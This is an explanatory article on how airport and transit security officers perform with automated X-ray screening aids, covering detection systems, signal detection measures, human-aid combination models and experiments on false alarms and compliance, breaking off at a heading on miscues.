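# Human performance with automated screening aids in security operations

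## What do automated screening aids do, and what is left to the officer?

An automated screening aid is software that signals or marks a possible threat for a security officer inspecting bags, people or identity documents. The best-known aids are used at airport checkpoints, where the software draws a coloured frame around a possible bomb or knife on an X-ray image and an officer judges whether the object is a threat. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, an experimental study of subway security, describes the same kind of aid at public-transport checkpoints. "Security operations" here means physical screening, not the monitoring of computer networks for intrusions, a separate field that shares the name.

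Most of the evidence on how officers use such aids comes from experiments with airport staff, whom the studies call "screeners" or "operators". Many of the experiments come from one group of Swiss researchers around Adrian Schwaninger, at the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland and the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA). CASRA also develops tests and training for the officers it studies.

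### From the belt to release or search

Whether a laptop may stay inside a cabin case depends on the screening aid. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/187* (2015) requires passengers to take out laptops and other large electrical items for separate screening, unless the airport's explosives detection system meets a standard called C2 or higher.

The case then goes through the X-ray machine and its image appears on an officer's screen. The officer searches the image for prohibited items and decides whether anything in it could be a threat. If not, the passenger collects the case. If so, the case goes to a secondary search. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a secondary search in which another officer tests the case for traces of explosive or opens it.

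An aid can act at several points on this route. It can mark the image before the officer judges it. It can also send the case straight to the search table if it alarms, or release the case without anyone looking at the image if it doesn't. In *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999), the National Research Council divided inspection into five functions (setting up the equipment, presenting the item, searching, deciding and responding) and asked which fell to a person and which to a machine. In X-ray explosives detection, the machine does most of the searching. The trace detector at the search table is also an aid, but there the officer searches by wiping the bag, and the machine only analyses what the wipe picked up.

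In 1999 the officer decided what an alarm meant, and in many places the officer still does. The officer also still does some of the searching. The National Research Council pointed out that even an officer who is sure an alarm is false must look through the rest of the image, because a harmless object that sets off the alarm could be there to draw attention away from a smaller, real threat in the same bag.

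### Fixed views and rotatable images

The scanner determines which images the officer and the software have to work with. Older X-ray machines show the bag from one fixed angle, so a knife lying edge-on or under a laptop may be barely recognisable. Multi-view machines add a second image from about 90 degrees away. Computed tomography (CT), a technique from medicine, produces a three-dimensional image. *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, by the manufacturer Smiths Detection, explains that the scanner spins around the bag and takes hundreds of images at slightly different angles, which a computer combines. The officer can rotate the resulting image through 360 degrees and slice through it, according to CASRA (2020).

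Overlapping objects and awkward viewing angles make items harder for both software and people to recognise. Suppliers repeatedly reported this when Swiss researchers surveyed them for CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). CT reduces both problems but has lower spatial resolution.

### The main kinds of aid

An explosives detection system flags items by their material, regardless of shape. In the CT systems for checked baggage that a committee of the US National Academies studied, software estimates the material properties of each item in the image and compares them with criteria for explosives. The committee noted after meetings in 2008 and 2009 that, strictly speaking, the scanner does not detect explosives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, required an alarm when the system detected explosive material,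 but also when an item prevented detection or the contents were too dense to analyse. The laptop in the cabin case could therefore set off an alarm merely because it is opaque to the scanner. The officer sees a red frame around the suspect area, as in the sample images in Merks and Schwaninger's *Single-View, Multi-View and 3D Imaging for Baggage Screening* (2019).

Multi-view systems of standard C2 are usually said to detect 75–90% of explosives and raise a false alarm on 6–20% of harmless bags. These figures come from *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) and in part from a 2015 paper, yet Huegli and colleagues still gave them as the state of the art in 2025. They do not describe the CT scanners that the next standard, C3, calls for, which lets both liquids and laptops stay in the bag.

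Prohibited-item detection systems recognise objects by shape, and a long metal strut in the frame of a wheeled case can look like a knife. The systems use deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and developers need hundreds or thousands of images to train a system on one category of item. Almost all of the products in CASRA's survey could find guns, knives and other sharp objects, and some also found hand grenades or power banks. Most draw a coloured box around the item but show its category and the software's confidence level only if the airport asks for them, so the officer may not be told what the software has detected.

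The performance figures for these systems come from their suppliers. In 2023, the suppliers who gave CASRA numbers reported detection rates above 80%, and often above 90%, for almost every category. They reported false alarm rates between almost 0 and 10%, with an average below 5%. Some suppliers declined to answer, and two of the ten companies covered had not updated their information since the first survey round in 2021. CASRA warned against comparing products because there was no common set of test items. As late as March 2026, the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reported that suppliers' claims had been difficult to verify independently.

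Official testing has begun. The European Civil Aviation Conference's public equipment list, issued on 10 April (ECAC, 2026), has two entries for prohibited-item detection that meet its Standard 1, one with software from SeeTrue and one from Smiths Detection. Each approval covers named CT scanners and even tray models. The list gives no hit or false alarm rates, so an airport can see from it that a product passed but not by how much.

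Screening passengers' bags is only one use of automated aids. The European Commission (2023) allowed prohibited-item detection, combined with explosives detection, for items carried by people other than passengers. In *AI in Airport Security*, Holden, Lane and colleagues (2026) present prohibited-item detection as a way to improve the screening of airport workers in the United States.

Body scanner software marks the area of the body where something may be under the clothing, usually on a plain outline figure, and an officer checks that area by hand. Some metal detectors also show where an object is, but less precisely. Under the European rules of January 2020, a walk-through detector that worked together with a shoe detector had to show which of at least two zones contained the metal. The lowest zone could reach no more than 35 cm above the floor.

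At the identity check, face-matching software compares a live picture of the traveller with the photograph in the passport or identity card. The threat is an impostor, so a failed match serves as an alarm, and the officer then has to compare the two faces and decide whether they show the same person.

### Why most alarms are false

Whatever the aid inspects, its output for each item is either an alarm or no alarm, and the item either contains a threat or does not. That gives four possible outcomes:

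| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The same four terms describe the officer's own decisions and the combined result of aid and officer. If the aid fails to flag a bomb but the officer spots it, the bag is a miss for the aid and a hit for the officer. Which term applies also depends on what the aid is designed to detect. If a cabin bag holds a knife but no explosive, an explosives detection system that gives no alarm has made a correct rejection, and an officer who takes this to mean that the bag is safe has misunderstood the system. An alarm can also mark the wrong place in an image that contains a threat elsewhere, which researchers call a miscue.

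The software marks an item when it looks suspicious enough to reach a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless items. Designers usually choose a low threshold, as Huegli and colleagues observed in 2025. They do so because a false alarm takes a few minutes at the search table, whereas a missed bomb can destroy an aircraft. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also chose a low threshold for checked baggage, and the National Academies committee reported a correspondingly high level of false alarms. The TSA estimated at the time that each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate cost the government millions of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

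Bombs are so rare that no plausible improvement in the software would make most alarms correct. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a bomb. An aid at the low end of the 2018 range, with a false alarm rate of 6% and a hit rate of 75%, would raise about 60,000 false alarms for every bomb that came through, and would miss one bomb in four. An aid at the high end, with a false alarm rate of 20%, would raise about 200,000 false alarms per bomb.

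Most of an aid's alarms can be false even in experiments, where threats are far more common than at real checkpoints. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, gave officers 384 test images, 16 of which contained a bomb. Their simulated aid had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, and was right on 90% of images. These rates work out to 12 correct alarms and about 33 false ones, so nearly three in four alarms were wrong.

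### Following the aid, and testing the officer

Researchers measure the officer's response to an aid in two ways. Compliance is how often the officer reports a threat when the aid alarms. Reliance is how often the officer clears an item when there is no alarm. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, treat both as behavioural measures of trust, distinct from the trust officers report in questionnaires.

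Neither compliance nor reliance measures whether the officer was right. In the 2022 experiment, someone who reported a threat on 15 of the 45 or so alarms would have had a compliance rate of one third, whether those reports included all 12 bombs that raised an alarm or only three of them. Complete reliance would have let through the four bombs that raised no alarm. The experiment also included 32 images with guns and knives, which an explosives detection system is not designed to detect.

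Real threats are so rare at checkpoints that an airport can hardly judge its officers by how well they detect them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into the images of real bags during normal work. Airports also run covert tests, in which people carry simulated threats through the checkpoint. Together, the two methods raise the share of inspected bags that seem to contain a threat to about 2–4%, according to Huegli and colleagues (2022).

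The European rules of January 2020 require projected threats to appear all over the bag, not in a fixed position, and without warning to the officer. After the officer responds, the system must show whether the threat was projected. If an officer reports a threat and the message shows that none was projected, the officer knows that the suspicion concerns the real bag. The system must keep each officer's results for at least twelve months.

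### Three ways of dividing the work

Two airports can buy the same aid but leave their officers with quite different jobs. Suppose the explosives detection system has put a red frame on the laptop in the cabin case.

Under **on-screen alarm resolution**, the officer studies the frame and decides whether the case needs a search. Clearing a case on the spot saves time when most alarms are false, but the officer can also clear a case containing a bomb that the aid had found.

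Under **automated decision**, a bag that triggers an alarm goes to the search table without anyone judging the image first. Officers still inspect the images without an alarm, at least for guns and knives. Every false alarm therefore leads to a search, and Huegli and colleagues gave this burden in 2025 as the reason some countries keep on-screen alarm resolution. A site can also mix the two approaches. In the American checked-baggage system that the National Academies committee examined, bags that the scanner could not analyse went directly to the inspection room, while an officer could clear the other alarms on screen.

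**Alarm-only viewing** means that officers see only the images of flagged bags and the rest move on without manual inspection, as a supplier describes it in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*. For cabin baggage this takes both an explosives detection system and a prohibited-item detection system, because with only one, nobody would check the unflagged bags for the threats the other detects. Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that the Smiths Detection approval of April 2026 covers alarm-only viewing. If the older false alarm rates of up to 20% for one aid and about 5% for the other held for such a pair, officers would see at most about a quarter of the images. They would also be unable to catch at the screen any threat that both aids had missed.

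### What else shapes the result

The division of work is one of many influences on the officer's performance. The National Research Council's 1999 table listed several dozen, under the headings of task, operator, machine and environment. They can be grouped more simply into individual, context and system factors. Individual factors are the officer's traits and cognitive limits, such as experience with X-ray images, in which many objects look nothing like they do to the naked eye. Context factors lie in the organisation and the surroundings, and include pressure from waiting passengers, which the 1999 table lists at every step from presenting the bag to responding to an alarm. System factors are properties of the aid, such as whether it frames the suspect object or only the whole bag.

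The groups partly overlap. For example, the time an officer has for each alarm depends on how the airport staffs its lanes and how many alarms the aid produces.

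## How is the performance of officer and aid together measured?

To find out whether officers work better with an aid, an airport needs a score that it can calculate for the officer alone, for the aid alone and for the two together. Neither the hit rate nor the false alarm rate is enough by itself, because an officer can reach a 100% hit rate by sending every bag to the search table and avoid all false alarms by clearing every bag. Most researchers therefore combine the two rates using signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of uncertain yes-or-no decisions that dates from the 1940s.

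### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

In this theory, each image gives the officer or the software some amount of evidence for a threat. Bags with threats give more evidence on average than harmless bags, but the two ranges overlap. The standard version assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of bag and that the two curves have the same width. The officer or the software reports a threat when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the decision criterion.

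Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

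An aid with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7% has a d′ of about 2.15, the difference between the z values of the two rates (0.67 and −1.48). An aid that raised alarms at random would have equal hit and false alarm rates and a d′ of 0. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) describe a d′ of 5 as near perfect.

The usual measure of the criterion is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the two curves, positive when the judge is reluctant to report a threat and negative when the judge is quick to do so. For this aid c is 0.40. Lowering the threshold until the aid caught 90% of threats would raise the false alarm rate to about 19% and reduce c to about −0.2. However, d′ would still be about 2.15, because the aid would be no better at telling bombs from laptops.

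A positive c does not mean that the threshold is too high, because the best threshold depends on how common threats are and how bad each kind of error is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the rule for calculating it. By that rule, when one bag in a million contains a threat, the example aid's threshold is right only if a missed threat is as bad as roughly 420,000 false alarms. An operator who thinks a missed bomb is worse than that should set the threshold lower.

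A perfect score makes d′ infinite, because z(100%) is infinite. Bartlett and McCarley avoided this with a common correction that adds half a case to each of the four possible outcomes. An officer who finds all 16 bombs in a test then has a hit rate of 16.5/17, or 97%, and one who finds all 100 in a longer test has 99.5%. If both have a false alarm rate of 7%, the first officer's d′ is about 3.4 and the second's about 4.1, although neither missed a bomb. Very high values of d′ from short tests are therefore partly a product of the correction.

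### Percentage correct and the positive predictive value

Percentage correct is close to useless as a score when threats are rare, yet researchers often describe an aid by its "reliability", which usually means the same thing. In the 2022 experiment by Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, the simulated aid was right on 90% of images, but bombs were so rare that an aid that never raised an alarm would have been right on 96%.

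Neither percentage correct nor d′ tells the officer how seriously to take an alarm. That is the job of the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 bags contain a threat. The example aid raises an alarm on 75% of the 300 bags with threats, which makes 225 correct alarms, and on 7% of the 9,700 harmless bags, which makes 679 false ones. Of the 904 alarms, 225 are correct, or about 25%. In general, with prevalence p, hit rate H and false alarm rate F:

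positive predictive value = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When one bag in a million contains a threat, about one alarm in 93,000 is correct. For half the alarms to be correct at that prevalence, the aid would need a false alarm rate below one in a million. The table gives the results for the same aid at four levels of prevalence, with a d′ of 2.15 at each.

| Bags with a threat | Aid's percentage correct | Percentage correct if the aid never alarmed | Alarms that are correct |
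|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 50% | 91% |
| 30% | 88% | 70% | 82% |
| 3% | 92% | 97% | 25% |
| 1 in a million | 93% | 99.9999% | about 1 in 93,000 |

As threats become rarer, the aid's percentage correct rises, but its alarms become almost useless as evidence of a threat. The bags it doesn't flag become less likely to contain a threat, mainly because fewer bags contain one. About one in 120 unflagged bags contains a threat when prevalence is 3%, and about one in 3.7 million when prevalence is one in a million.

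Aids with the same sensitivity can also differ in predictive value. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) describes an experiment with three simulated explosives detection systems. One had a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and another had 60% and 5%. Both had a d′ of about 1.9, but about 30% of the first system's alarms were correct, compared with about 50% of the second's. The third system, with rates of 21% and 5%, had a d′ of only 0.8, but its alarms were correct as often as the first system's. Officers tend to be more willing to follow alarms when the predictive value is higher.

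### The best that two judges could do

If an officer and an aid make different mistakes, they can do better together than either does alone. Suppose the officer alone detects 70% of threats and wrongly reports 7% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 2.0. The example aid has a d′ of 2.15. If the errors of the two are independent, so that a harmless bag that sets off the aid is no more likely than any other to fool the officer, the best possible combined value is

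√(2.0² + 2.15²) ≈ 2.94

The formula above can be derived by imagining that someone could read both amounts of evidence as numbers and add them, with a weight of a for the officer's and b for the aid's. The centres of the two bell curves would be 2.0a + 2.15b apart. The width of each curve would be √(a² + b²), which is less than a + b because independent errors partly cancel. The ratio of distance to width is greatest when each weight is proportional to the judge's d′, and the formula gives this maximum. Equal weights give 2.93, so the exact weights hardly matter for two judges of similar skill.

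At a false alarm rate of 7%, an officer and aid with a combined d′ of 2.94 detect about 93% of threats, compared with 70% for the officer alone and 75% for the aid alone.

An aid that gives only a yes or no cannot deliver all of this, because the officer learns only whether the software's score passed the threshold, not the score itself. A bag that barely passes the threshold gets the same red frame as one with an extremely high score. The officer can only require less evidence from the image after an alarm and more when there is none. According to Meyer and Kuchar's formulas, an officer using the example aid should require about a tenth of the usual strength of evidence after an alarm (measured as the ratio of the likelihoods of threat and no threat) and nearly four times the usual strength without an alarm. The size of this shift depends only on the aid, not on the officer's own ability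 or the consequences of errors.

Meyer and Kuchar computed the best attainable result for many combinations of officer and aid, and found that a simple formula came close to all of them:

√(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 × d′₁ × d′₂)

For the example, this gives a d′ of about 2.71, or detection of roughly 89% of threats at the same false alarm rate, so a yes-or-no aid can still provide most of the gain. The gain is largest when officer and aid are about equally good. An officer with a d′ of 1 working with an aid with a d′ of 2 can reach at most about 2.06, barely better than the aid alone.

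All of these ceilings assume that the officer and the aid make independent errors. This is doubtful in X-ray screening, because cluttered images are difficult for both people and software. If officer and aid are similarly sensitive and tend to fail on the same bags, there is less to gain from combining them.

The division of work also determines which results an airport has to count. Under automated decision, a bag goes to the search table if either the aid or the officer flags it. In alarm-only viewing, both must flag it. If the aid doesn't change how the example officer judges images, the first arrangement detects about 93% of threats with a false alarm rate of 14%, and the second detects 53% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Their d′ values are about 2.5 and 2.6, so they look nearly equivalent on that measure alone, although the second misses six times as many threats as the first.

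### The simulated baggage experiment

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2022) tested how close people come to these ceilings. Participants judged from coloured X-ray images whether passengers' bags contained a knife, both alone and with an aid that gave its verdict as text and was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, the researchers varied factors including when the verdict appeared relative to the image, how certain participants could be about what they were looking for, and how many bags contained a knife.

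Because participants also worked alone, the researchers could check whether the aid helped. They could also use each person's unaided performance and the aid's to calculate what the two should achieve together under a given rule for settling disagreements. Bartlett and McCarley had set out seven such rules, or models, in 2017 for a simpler task in which people judged whether there were more blue or orange dots. They recruited 113 participants at an Australian university for three experiments, and their aid was also right 93% of the time.

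The table lists the seven rules. The third column applies them to the example officer, whose d′ is 2.0, and an aid with a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%, which give it a d′ of 2.95. The last column shows how much each rule overestimated (+) or underestimated (−) the d′ of the participants in the dot task.

| Rule | How the two reach a decision | d′ of the example pair | Error in the dot task |
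|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Add both amounts of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 3.57 | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting | Add both amounts with equal weights | 3.50 | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | The person shifts the criterion by the ideal amount after each verdict | 3.31 | +0.69 |
| Either one reports | Report a threat if the person or the aid does | 3.14 | +0.46 |
| Best decides | The more sensitive of the two decides every case | 2.95 | +0.29 |
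| Probability matching | The person gives way to the aid in 93% of disagreements | 2.84 | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | The person gives way in half of disagreements | 2.37 | −0.27 |

In the dot task, the aid raised participants' d′ by 0.54 on average, but they would have done better still if every decision had been left to whichever was more sensitive, the participant or the aid (usually the aid). In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. This in principle removes the limit on performance with a yes-or-no aid, but it did not increase participants' gains. They never came near that limit, so it was not what restricted their performance.

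In the baggage task, people did worse. Boskemper and colleagues compared people's performance with several models and found it closest to the least efficient one, the coin flip, whatever they varied. For the example pair, the coin-flip model gives a d′ of 2.37, while 3.31 is attainable. With false alarms at 7%, the officer would detect about 82% of the knives with the aid's help. The aid alone would detect 93%, and an officer who made the best use of its verdicts would detect about 97%.

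Participants did not necessarily settle disagreements at random. In the dot task, Bartlett and McCarley found that two explanations fitted the data almost equally well. Either people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, or each person gave way to the aid at a fixed rate, which differed widely between people. Bartlett and McCarley leaned towards the first explanation, because it implied a consistent habit across participants and because people in many other detection tasks also adjust their criterion too little.

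People do seem able to pool judgements with each other. Enright (2018), in *Collaborative Visual Search*, had pairs of people look for knives in X-ray images of bags, and their sensitivity fell between two versions of the equal-weighting prediction. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, likewise reported that pairs of people were considerably more efficient than people with an aid, even though the aid had a d′ of 3. The difficulty of pooling judgements with an aid therefore seems related to the partner being a machine.

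It is less clear how far the baggage result applies to checkpoints. The aid judged the whole image in words, whereas most checkpoint aids put a frame around the suspect object. Meyer and Kuchar describe an experiment in which people searched for a longer line among shorter ones and benefited from a cue only when it showed them where to look. A frame might therefore bring people closer to the ceiling. However, the shortfall also occurs outside baggage screening. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, the average participant became more accurate with an algorithm's help but remained less accurate than the algorithm alone.

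An airport that scored its officers only by their distance from the optimum could improve the score by using a less reliable aid. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and found that people came closer to the optimum with poor aids. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, explained that this is no achievement, because the best thing to do with a very poor aid is to ignore it, and people who underuse every aid will do that anyway. *Leaving money on the table* (2026), with 127 participants, found that people fell furthest short of the optimum with the most reliable aid and the most difficult task.

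Comparing the officer's result with the aid's is simpler but can also mislead. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, students with a plain yes-or-no aid exceeded the aid's d′ by about 70%, 41% and 11% when the aid was 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. No one worked without an aid, so these figures don't measure how much the aid contributed. The study also excluded a participant because his accuracy fell below the aid's. This makes the remaining participants look better against the aid, because it removes one of the outcomes the comparison is meant to detect.

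### Response times, confidence and trust

Two officers with the same d′ may differ in how long they take, which matters when passengers are waiting. Researchers usually separate the time taken to report a threat from the time taken to clear a bag. Reporting time mostly reflects how quickly the officer finds the object, while clearance time depends more on when the officer decides to stop looking. If an aid makes clearances faster, officers may be giving up sooner, and only the hit rate will show whether they miss more threats as a result.

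When a test has a time limit, a slow response can count as an error. Chavaillaz and colleagues gave officers 20 seconds per image and counted no answer as a clearance, so an officer still studying a knife when time ran out was scored as having missed it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* used response times to calculate the "capacity coefficient", the ratio of processing efficiency with the aid to efficiency without it. In a task of sorting shapes, correct advice left efficiency about the same, although the aid still improved results when the task was difficult.

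If officers rate how sure they are instead of only answering yes or no, researchers can treat each step on the scale as a separate criterion and calculate a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each. The resulting curve shows whether the two bell curves have the same width, as d′ assumes. Ratings could also help decide between the two explanations of the dot task. People who shift their criterion should overrule the aid mostly when they are sure of themselves, while people who give way to it at a fixed rate should do so equally often whether or not they are sure. In the CASRA experiment, officers were less confident about bare explosives than about complete bombs, and they also detected fewer of the bare explosives when they worked without the aid.

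Trust questionnaires record what people think of the aid. Whether those opinions predict how people use it is covered with the evidence on individual officers. The questionnaire in the subway study covered perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. The study compared three kinds of alarm on each of these measures, separately at three levels of reliability. Only one of the 15 tests was significant. With that many tests at a 5% significance level, one significant result could easily be chance, particularly with six people at each reliability level.

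### What laboratory prevalence does to each measure

Half of the images in the experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues contained a gun or knife, and 30% of those in the subway study contained a forbidden item. Both rates are far higher than at any real checkpoint. Such high prevalence most affects the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. In the subway study, the aid with 90% reliability was right on 27 of every 34 alarms, or 79%. At a prevalence of 3%, the same aid would be right on about 22% of its alarms.

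The criterion also changes with how often people see targets. A research abstract quoted in the blog post *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) reports that when targets are rare, observers become more reluctant to report one, miss more of them and clear images faster. When 98% of the bags in a simulated search contained a target, observers became more willing to report one and false alarms rose, but they did not report targets any faster. Hit rates and clearance times from a laboratory where half the bags contain a weapon therefore can't be used as estimates of those at a checkpoint.

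In theory d′ is immune to all this, and Chavaillaz and colleagues relied on that when they chose their ratio of images. For X-ray images the assumption is shaky. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, point to studies of varying prevalence that favour another measure, dₐ, which allows the two bell curves to differ in width:

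dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for harmless bags divided by the width for bags with threats. The studies support a value of 0.6, which means that the evidence from threats varies more than the evidence from harmless bags. Suppose that with a new aid an officer's hit rate rises from 75% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 7% to 19%. Measured by d′, the officer has only become more ready to report a threat, but measured by dₐ, sensitivity has risen from 1.9 to 2.2. If dₐ is the better measure, an officer who becomes more reluctant to report threats because they are rare will have a higher d′ without getting better at telling threats from harmless bags.

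Ratings of trust and confidence also depend on how often the alarms people have seen were correct. In the CASRA experiment, about 30% of alarms were correct for the aid with a hit rate of 86% and a false alarm rate of 20%. CASRA estimates that only about 1–2% of images at working checkpoints contain real or simulated explosives, even counting projected images and covert tests. At that prevalence, only 4–8% of the same aid's alarms would be correct, and officers might well rate it lower.

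## What do officers do when the aid is wrong?

An aid can raise a false alarm, miss a threat or put its frame in the wrong place (a miscue). Distinguishing between searching an image and judging what is in it helps show how these errors mislead an officer. *Errors in visual search* describes a scheme from radiology that makes this distinction by tracking people's eyes. A miss is a search error if the person never looks at the target, a recognition error if they look at it only briefly, and a decision error if they look at it for a long time.

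False alarms mainly affect judgement. When a red frame surrounds a bomb, the officer almost certainly looks at it, so an officer who clears the bag has probably seen the bomb and mistaken it for something harmless. Misses and miscues can interfere with the search, because the officer may stop looking too soon or look in the wrong place.

### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Officers who meet many false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones as well, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Hügli (also spelled Huegli), Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, looked for this effect in 122 airport officers. This is the experiment with three simulated explosives detection systems that CASRA summarised in its 2021 newsletter.

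The officers searched for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A bare explosive is dangerous because someone could add the detonator and the other parts after the checkpoint. It is also hard to recognise, because without wires or a battery it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

One aid had the error rates of multi-view systems then in use. Another had a stricter threshold, and the third simulated a policy of turning on the typical system for only a quarter of bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

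| Aid | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms that were correct | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| On for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Officers detected between 79% and 88% of complete bombs whichever aid they had, including the one that found only 21%. But with the typical system, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives, so officer and system together detected fewer of these than the system would have found alone. Hättenschwiler and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2018 for an aid on single-view machines.

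The officers' scepticism also helped them clear most of the typical system's false alarms. CASRA reported that they sent about the same share of harmless bags to search with this system as with the two aids that raised far fewer false alarms.

### Probability matching

Compliance in the table stays close to the share of correct alarms. This looks like probability matching, the habit of responding to a signal about as often as the signal is correct.

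Acting on alarms only as often as they are correct is a mistake for an officer with no other information. Suppose that 30% of alarms are correct and an officer reports a random 30% of them. Then 58% of the decisions are right (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), whereas clearing every alarm would make 70% right. If a missed bomb is worse than about two and a third needless searches, the best policy is to search after every alarm. Otherwise, acting on a random share of alarms is no better than clearing them all.

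Officers can also look at the image. An officer who never made a mistake would accept all the correct alarms and no others, so their compliance would also equal the predictive value. The match in the table is therefore consistent with perfect judgement as well as with guesswork. These officers were not guessing, because accepting a random 28% of alarms would have caught only 28% of the explosives that the aid marked, and they caught about half of even the difficult ones. CASRA also found that they followed correct alarms more often than false ones.

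For the same reason, compliance is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect. An officer who accepts 70% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones complies with 28% of all alarms when 30% of them are correct. With an aid whose alarms are correct half the time, the same officer complies with 40%, despite treating correct and false alarms as before. The share of alarms that are correct could by itself explain more than half of the difference in compliance between the first two aids in the table.

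The dismissed alarms on bare explosives are better evidence, because this problem was greatest with the aid that raised the most false alarms. But officers may have dismissed some of these alarms because they didn't recognise the explosive. An officer can take an alarm seriously, study the image and still see only a lump of organic material.

### Is it reasonable to dismiss alarms?

Whether the officers' habit makes sense depends on how many searches it saves for each explosive it lets through. Suppose the typical system in the experiment raises 100 alarms, 30 of them correct, and all the explosives are bare. If officers dismiss half of the correct alarms and, say, 80% of the 70 false ones, they save 56 searches and let 15 explosives through. That is worthwhile only if a missed explosive is no worse than about four needless searches.

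At a checkpoint, the same habit is easier to defend. If one bag in a million contains a bare explosive, the typical system raises about 200,000 false alarms for every such bag. Officers who dismiss 80% of these avoid 160,000 searches, and by dismissing half of the correct alarms they miss 0.43 of an explosive on average. They avoid about 370,000 searches for each explosive missed this way. At five minutes each, those searches would take about 31,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work for one person.

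On those figures, few passengers would want officers to dismiss the alarms. But the result depends on the guess that one bag in a million contains an explosive. If explosives are a hundred times rarer, dismissing the alarms saves 1,700 working years for each explosive missed, and spending that effort on other security measures might save more lives. CASRA also considers it unworkable to search 20% of all bags.

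Low predictive value is no reason to ignore an alarm completely. With the typical system, an alarm multiplies the odds of an explosive by 4.3 (86% divided by 20%), however rare explosives are. An officer should therefore act on somewhat weaker evidence when the aid has framed an object. Daily experience gives officers little reason to do so, because those who dismiss alarms at a real checkpoint will almost never learn that one was correct. Airports can prevent officers from dismissing alarms by sending every alarmed bag to search, if the aid's false alarm rate is low enough.

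### Telling people about false alarms

Another possible remedy is to tell users how often the aid raises false alarms, so that they expect them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 participants from a Canadian university, who looked for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Half of the images contained a mine.

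The aid had two settings with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.0. On the low setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. On the high setting, it raised false alarms on 24% of the images without a mine and missed 10% of the mines. All participants used both settings, but only half knew which one was on and how often to expect a false alarm.

Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. This is probably because most alarms were still correct, 87% on the low setting and 79% on the high one. The high setting also produced more alarms, 57 per 100 images compared with 45, so people who followed the aid reported more mines. This fits the result from the airport officers, whose compliance was similar for false alarm rates of 20% and 5% when the predictive value was the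 same. The false alarm rate seems to affect officers' responses only by changing how often an alarm is correct.

Informed participants kept nearly the same criterion on both settings and trusted the aid more, but they were no better at telling mines from rocks. The aid hardly helped anyone. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the aid on the high setting than in that practised block without it.

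The information was also somewhat misleading. Participants were told to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of trials, but these percentages applied only to images without a mine, so the true shares were 12% and 6%. They still trusted the aid more than people who had been told nothing. The experiment is a poor guide to what a similar briefing would do at a checkpoint, because the participants were students, half the images contained a mine, and most alarms were correct, whereas almost every alarm at a checkpoint is false.

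### Miscues: the frame in the wrong place

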